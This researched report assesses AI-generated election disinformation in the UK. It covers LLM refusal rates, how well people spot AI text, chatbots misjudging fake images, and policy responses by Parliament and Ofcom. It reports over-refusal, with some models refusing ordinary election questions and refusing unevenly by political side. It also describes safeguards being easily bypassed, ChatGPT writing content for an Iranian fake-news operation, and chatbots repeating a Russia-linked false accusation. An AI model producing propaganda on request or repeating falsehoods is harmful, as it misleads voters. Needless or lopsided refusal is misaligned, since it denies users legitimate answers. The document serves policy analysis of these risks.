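Counting only explicit refusals as blocks, between 88% and 93% of the prompts got through. These figures slightly understate the effect of safeguards, because they include models such as GPT-2, which came out before safety training was common. The five oldest models apparently refused almost nothing. If they refused nothing, the eight newer ones must have refused about 20% of the prompts on MPs and 11% of those on voting, or roughly 16% overall. About 84% would then have got through the newer models, which is close to Jain's 85%.

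The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the studies tested different technologies with different prompts. Hardly any of the models scored near the average, either. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test, and most of the others refused almost none. Still, Jain's broad claim was right for LLMs, even though his evidence was about a different technology.

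It is harder to say how many of these prompts a good model should refuse. The prompts did not indicate that the claims were false, and one of the supposed scandals was that an MP had approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should refuse them all, and their results show that refusing has drawbacks. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some ordinary election questions, though Gemini 1.0 Pro refused malicious prompts without refusing any ordinary ones. The three models that refused most were more likely to refuse when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one, and when it targeted a Labour MP than a Conservative.

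Williams and colleagues doubted that model safeguards could fully solve the problem, because a request for a tweet looks much the same whoever makes it. They thought companies had a better chance of catching misuse by looking for patterns across many requests.

For example, in a case from October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published the material. ChatGPT had evidently carried out the operatives' requests, and OpenAI stopped the operation only after detecting how they were using it. A test of single prompts would count this as a failure of the safeguards, but would not measure the detection that eventually stopped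 the operation.

### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

The models in DisElect are now old, and newer tests give mixed results. This is partly because "spreading disinformation" can mean either repeating a falsehood to someone who asks an honest question or writing propaganda for someone who wants it. Jain was talking about propaganda on request.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs regular audits that combine the two. The ten leading chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its testers write as three kinds of user: an innocent user, someone who already believes the claim, and a malign actor who wants material to spread. The 35%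 is therefore not comparable with Jain's 85%. It would also include a chatbot that repeated a false story from a bad website, which is a failure of fact-checking, not of safeguards against misuse.

Chatbots have also done well when asked honest questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which they did "surprisingly well". Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back.

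Election safeguards against deliberate misuse, however, were easy to bypass in tests of six popular AI models, according to *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026). *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests of six image generators in October, only one company had made real improvements. Logically tested the same kind of tool in 2023, but the pictures are much better now, so a high acceptance rate is more worrying than it was then.

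### Whether people can recognise the fakes

Jain had also predicted fakes that even experts would struggle to recognise. In paragraph 122, the committee described a similar problem as already existing, but only for audio and visual deepfakes, which experts "find increasingly difficult to identify". Logically was one of the committee's sources, but the company's own study from that summer gave little evidence that still pictures had reached this point, since most of the images were poor.

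For text, the best evidence is the second half of the work by Williams and colleagues. They recruited 2,340 people in the UK and showed each of them short pieces of election disinformation, half written by people and half by one of the 13 LLMs. The participants had to say which were which. Each model's score was the share of its texts that participants took for human writing, so guessing would produce a score of 50%.

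Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. Llama 3 reached 62% and Gemini 1.0 Pro 59%, and on average people judged text from both to be human more often than they did the real human writing. Education made no difference to how well people did. The models were least convincing on a false change to the polling date in one part of London, the kind of local message about where and when to vote that Jain expected on polling day. Their average score on it was 44%, compared with 53% for the accusation against an MP written in a left-wing voice.

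The conditions probably made the task easier than it is in real life. Participants knew that some of the texts might come from AI, and they saw 15 texts by the same model together, which can make repeated phrases stand out. But the texts were very short, which gave participants little to go on. The participants were also members of the public, so the experiment did not test Jain's claim about experts. The newspaper editors who ran the Iranian stories are a closer test of it, because judging copy is their job, although they presumably were not looking for AI.

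People can fail to notice that AI wrote something and still not believe it. In an earlier experiment with 697 people, which Williams and colleagues also review, participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. But they were good at recognising false tweets as false, scoring 0.92 out of 1 when a person had written the tweets and slightly lower, 0.89, when GPT-3 had.

### Detection by machine

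People increasingly ask chatbots whether a picture is real, and chatbots are bad at this. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models described an AI-made picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok and one of the Gemini models also said a fake photograph of a children's funeral in Iran was real.

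Mistakes like these can help an influence campaign. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the accusation. A suspicious voter who used these tools to check it could have become more convinced that it was true.

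Labels make it unnecessary to judge by eye whether an image is AI-generated. The company that makes an image generator attaches a digital marker to each picture that other software can look for. California's AI Transparency Act now requires such labels on AI-generated images. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots do not look for them. That should be easier to fix than poor judgement, because the information is already attached to the image.

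Labels still depend on the toolmaker's cooperation. CCDH noted that Meta listed six companies whose images it would cover when it announced in early 2024 that it would label AI images on its platforms. Stability AI, whose model had accepted every one of Logically's prompts, was not among them.

A warning on one post may also be missing from other posts of the same picture. CCDH found that X users had marked an AI-made image of Donald Trump at a cookout as fake in one post, but the image appeared in other posts without any warning. One of those had 369,500 views.

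## What Jain asked for, and what the committee and governments did

Jain made three proposals to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He wanted the government and Ofcom to specify which behaviour counts as foreign interference, more election material to carry a digital imprint (a label showing who is behind it), and a national AI body to support existing regulators without taking over their powers. The committee backed an arrangement much like the third and made no recommendation on the other two. Ofcom has since issued guidance on foreign interference, but Logically told a later inquiry that the guidance was unclear.

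### The three proposals

The National Security Act 2023 had just created the foreign interference offence, which covers certain conduct carried out for a foreign power and meant to interfere in UK affairs. Jain objected (Question 27) that the Act did not mention AI and that nobody had set out in detail which behaviours would qualify, whether people or machines carried them out. He said everyone had "a slightly different definition", so platforms, governments and companies like Logically had no practical way to look for the offence. He asked for "specific behavioural profiles" but did not describe one.

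Jain was right that the offence is hard to apply online. It depends on whom somebody is working for and what they intend, and a moderator can see neither from a post. The moderator may be able to see that 200 accounts opened in the same week and posted the same sentence within a minute, so a list of such patterns would help. The lack of any mention of AI is less of a problem. If a foreign agent runs a covert campaign to interfere in British politics, the offence would probably still apply even if a model wrote the posts.

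Jain thought an imprint scheme for material promoted by candidates was "quite limiting". He preferred what he believed to be the Scottish approach, in which any election-related content would carry an imprint. If all genuine campaign material has an imprint, a missing one is a reason to look more closely at a post, even before anyone decides whether its claims are true. Jain did not discuss the problems that propagandists can omit or falsify imprints and that such a broad rule could also cover ordinary voters who post about an election.

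Jain and Russell both wanted a national AI body but disagreed about its power. Russell proposed a stand-alone regulator that could make its own rules, because it would be impractical to go back to Parliament each time the technology changed. Developers would have to prove their systems met safety requirements, as the designers of nuclear plants do. The regulator could order the recall of any system that copied itself, broke into another computer or advised terrorists on biological weapons. Jain thought a central body working on every sector would take years to get anything done (Question 28).

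Russell also wanted a law requiring that people always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, which would apply directly to fake accounts run by AI. None of Jain's proposals would have required developers to improve their safeguards, despite his 85% figure. His first two would mainly have helped those who, like Logically, look for disinformation after it is published.

### How the committee treated disinformation

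In paragraph 114 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said LLMs would at first be a "force multiplier" for existing malicious activity rather than a source of new kinds of risk. It cited Jain, Blunsom, Anley and several regulators for this. The committee expected the most immediate security risks, including disinformation, to have impacts "ranging from minor to moderate" over the next three years.

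Those words come from the government's National Risk Register. On its scale, a minor event kills up to eight people or costs millions of pounds, and a moderate one kills 41 to 200 or costs hundreds of millions. This works reasonably well for terrorism or a cyberattack on a hospital, but badly for disinformation, since a country could lose faith in an election without any deaths or obvious financial cost. The committee said its categories were only approximate, but for disinformation the rating means very little.

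Its "reasonable worst case", which is more useful, is that states or other groups interfere in a national election, undermine confidence in it and leave people disagreeing for years about whether the result was valid. Jain had predicted false claims of a stolen or hacked vote, but the committee referred readers to an earlier edition of the risk register for details, so the scenario may not have come from him.

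The committee thought the main difficulty was that malicious actors could use new tools immediately, while government and industry took time to upgrade their defences. It recommended that the government work with industry to scale up existing measures against disinformation, cyberattacks, terrorism and child sexual abuse material. It also asked the government to report its progress and plans in its reply, with "a particular focus on disinformation in the context of upcoming elections". Jain's cost estimate and the 15% figure were the only statistics in the paragraphs on disinformation, so he probably helped make the case for urgency, though the government's chief scientific adviser had also told the committee she was "extremely worried".

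The recommendation fitted the committee's wider call to look beyond high-stakes AI safety, but the committee gave more space to commercial opportunities than to near-term risks. One of the ten recommendations in the executive summary was about immediate risks, and disinformation was one item in it.

The committee supported the government's existing plan to rely on sector regulators, with central teams to coordinate them. This was close to what Jain wanted, but ministers had published the plan six months before he spoke, and Anley had also urged them to carry it out. The committee complained that ministers were moving too slowly. The central teams had 23 staff, and regulators who gave evidence in November 2023 did not know how the teams would work. The committee also wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to demand information and audit AI systems.

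Russell also got part of what he wanted. The committee called for mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall, but thought it was too early for extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs.

### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Before publishing its report, the committee wrote to ask the government whether it was expanding its work against these threats. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, answered in January 2024. The committee reported that the government "declined to provide details" on that point, though it did list its existing work. The work it listed on disinformation included a Defending Democracy Taskforce, an Election Cell, media literacy work and the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT), which monitors false material online.

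The government replied to the full report in May 2024, about two months before the general election. Baroness Stowell wrote back that the government needed to go further. According to *Generative AI and LLMs*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, her letter dealt with competition, technology companies' influence over regulation, and copyright, on which she called the government's record "inadequate and deteriorating". The summary does not list disinformation among her concerns.

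The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after the election had brought Labour to power. The recommendation on countering disinformation had been written with upcoming elections in mind, and by then it had lost much of its urgency. Hansard records that Baroness Stowell named cybersecurity, child abuse material and terrorism among the risks in her opening speech, but not disinformation. Baroness Healy, who had questioned Jain in 2023, quoted the recommendation. Lord Vallance, replying for the government, mentioned the Online Safety Act's powers against illegal content but did not respond to her point.

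Lord Vallance promised a bill on AI, to follow an extensive consultation. It would put binding requirements on the few companies developing the most advanced models and give the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests such models, a basis in law. Existing regulators would oversee the use of AI in their own sectors. This was a compromise between Russell's position and Jain's.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, resembles the national "capability" Jain had asked for. In 2024 it had expert staff and early access to leading models, but companies gave that access voluntarily. Lord Vallance said the bill would focus on systems "that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". The bill would therefore have done little about the problem Jain described, because the models of 2023 could already write propaganda cheaply.

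Imprint rules for the whole UK took effect in November 2023. Parliament had passed them in the Elections Act 2022, well before Jain spoke, which may be why the committee did not discuss them. Broadly, paid political adverts need an imprint whoever places them, but unpaid posts need one only if they come from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners or office-holders. These rules are wider than the scheme Jain described but narrower than the one he wanted. They would not cover most of the overseas accounts that Marianna Spring described to MPs, because the people running those accounts were not registered campaigners and often had not paid for adverts.

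### Foreign interference under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, five weeks after the hearing. It made foreign interference a priority offence, which means that platforms have to assess the risk of it happening on their services and reduce that risk. Ofcom was to tell platforms how to do this.

Ofcom's Register of Risks, published in December 2024, provides some of the behavioural detail Jain wanted. Clean Up The Internet, a campaign group, quotes a passage in which Ofcom warned that people running foreign interference operations create fake profiles to spread material and impersonate authoritative sources, and use coordinated networks of accounts. Ofcom's codes of practice followed in March 2025. They require platforms to remove illegal content, train their moderators, test their algorithms and be open about how paid verification works, according to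 Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarised Ofcom's correspondence with a parliamentary committee.

In that correspondence, from February 2026, Ofcom acknowledged that the offence's high threshold made enforcement difficult and promised stronger codes later in the year. Better descriptions of suspicious behaviour can only partly help with enforcement, because a platform can use them to detect that accounts are working together but not that a foreign power is behind them.

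Logically also complained about the guidance, in written evidence to an inquiry that followed the Southport murders of July 2024. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours of the attack, and riots followed in several parts of the country. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), MPs reported hearing that Ofcom had failed to give platforms clear guidance on foreign interference, citing only Logically.

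### Jain's evidence in 2025

Jain gave oral evidence to the same inquiry on 18 March 2025. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of the activity around Southport had begun on Telegram and that bots had amplified it on X. He also said that Russian operations had changed since 2020 and now rarely invented messages. Instead, they amplified what people in the target country were already saying, which made it hard to distinguish the foreign operation from genuine opinion.

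This makes his 2023 proposal harder to carry out. A behavioural profile works best when foreign accounts do something that domestic ones do not. Jain said it was fairly simple to identify foreign interference afterwards, but not while it was happening. In the Southport case, he said, it had taken a few hours, by which time the story was "out of control". He wanted investment in minute-by-minute and hour-by-hour monitoring. He also thought the authorities should have released more information early on, because the lack of it had left room for rumours.

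Jain's main new proposal was about fact-checking. Meta was replacing professional fact-checkers with "community notes", in which users add context to posts. Jain saw some merit in the notes because they are cheap and draw on local knowledge, but they can be slow and do not always reach a conclusion. He suggested that professionals check the most dangerous claims and users deal with the rest. He wanted UK law to require platforms to have some form of professional fact-checking programme, as he said Europe did. By his own description, however, the European rule only required platforms to report whether they had one.

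Jain disclosed that Logically was part of Meta's and TikTok's programmes, so he was asking Parliament to require a service that his company sold. A legal requirement might have protected income from those programmes when the company needed it, since Logically went into administration three months later.

He said much less about AI as a threat than he had in 2023, and spoke of it mostly as a way to help fact-checkers find the most harmful material sooner. Logically's written evidence covered the threat. MPs cited it and testimony from Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, for the claim that somebody could build a system to read users' moods, imitate their profiles and tailor messages to them for as little as $400. Like the $1,000 figure, this price covers making the material but not finding an audience for it.

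### The 2025 report and the government's position

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the 2024 riots even if it had been fully in force. The Act deals with illegal content and harm to children, and most misinformation is neither illegal nor aimed at children. The committee wanted platforms to make posts less prominent once fact-checkers had found them false, and wanted visible labels on all AI-generated content.

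They also recommended that the government and Ofcom work with platforms to track the "techniques and behaviours" of disinformation actors. Jain had asked for something similar in 2023, though he was not the only witness to stress behaviour. They asked which department was in charge, since the Home Office, the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office and the technology department all appeared to share responsibility.

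Ofcom told the committee that the legal position of chatbots was "not entirely clear", but Baroness Jones, a technology minister, said the Act covered generative AI. The government kept to her view in its response, which the committee published in October 2025 as its *3rd Special Report* (2025). *Online Safety, Generative AI And Misinformation* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the government refused to bring in new online safety legislation for generative AI platforms. The government also said it would keep the advertising money behind viral falsehoods "under review".

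The committee tried again in spring 2026. In its response to a consultation on children's wellbeing online, it urged the government to reconsider the report and legislate in the new parliamentary session. Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections* describes a related letter to ministers about harmful algorithms, which followed a hearing on restricting social media for under-16s. The main argument for changing the law had become protecting children, which has little to do with foreign campaigns or elections.

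### Free-speech objections

Some groups thought the government was already doing too much. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) argued that the state's role online was to uphold the rule of law while protecting free expression and privacy. On this view, officials should not police false statements that are legal. The Free Speech Union said the inquiry's questions assumed far more harm from misinformation and algorithms than anyone had demonstrated.

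Big Brother Watch, the Free Speech Union and others raised concerns with MPs that NSOIT monitored lawful political speech with too little oversight. The Lords committee had wanted the government to scale up NSOIT, along with other existing measures. An earlier Commons committee had asked for an independent review of the team's work, but the government refused, and Baroness Jones said that ministers were answerable for it. The 2025 report proposed a compromise in which NSOIT would continue, but with a basis in law and supervision by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

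Jain responded to such objections by focusing on behaviour instead of content. He told MPs that bots should not have freedom of expression, and a platform can act against a coordinated network regardless of which side of an argument the network supports. He was also cautious about making users prove who they are, because whistleblowers need anonymity. That caution is in tension with his earlier wish for imprints on all election content.

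Jain's argument works well for networks of fake accounts. But he also wanted to replace Meta's term "co-ordinated inauthentic behaviour" with "co-ordinated adversarial behaviour", which would include real people who organise with malicious intent. Calling real people malicious requires a judgement about their aims, not just a factual check of whether their accounts are fake, and their supporters may disagree with the people they criticise. When the chair asked who should decide what counts as harm, Jain called it "a really challenging question" and said the UK could be slightly more prescriptive than it was.

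Focusing on behaviour also does not answer the Free Speech Union's point about evidence. Its doubt is reasonable for elections, where researchers have found plenty of disinformation but little proof that it changed votes. There is less reason for doubt about Southport, where false claims about the killer circulated just before people attacked mosques, although nobody can say how much of the violence would have happened without those claims.

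Logically and one of its critics, Big Brother Watch, both criticised the Online Safety Act's new false communications offence, which covers messages that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause harm. They objected that its loose wording could fail to protect either users' safety or their freedom of expression. X asked Ofcom for clear examples of what the offence covered. Ofcom declined, saying examples would lead platforms to take an "insufficiently nuanced" approach.
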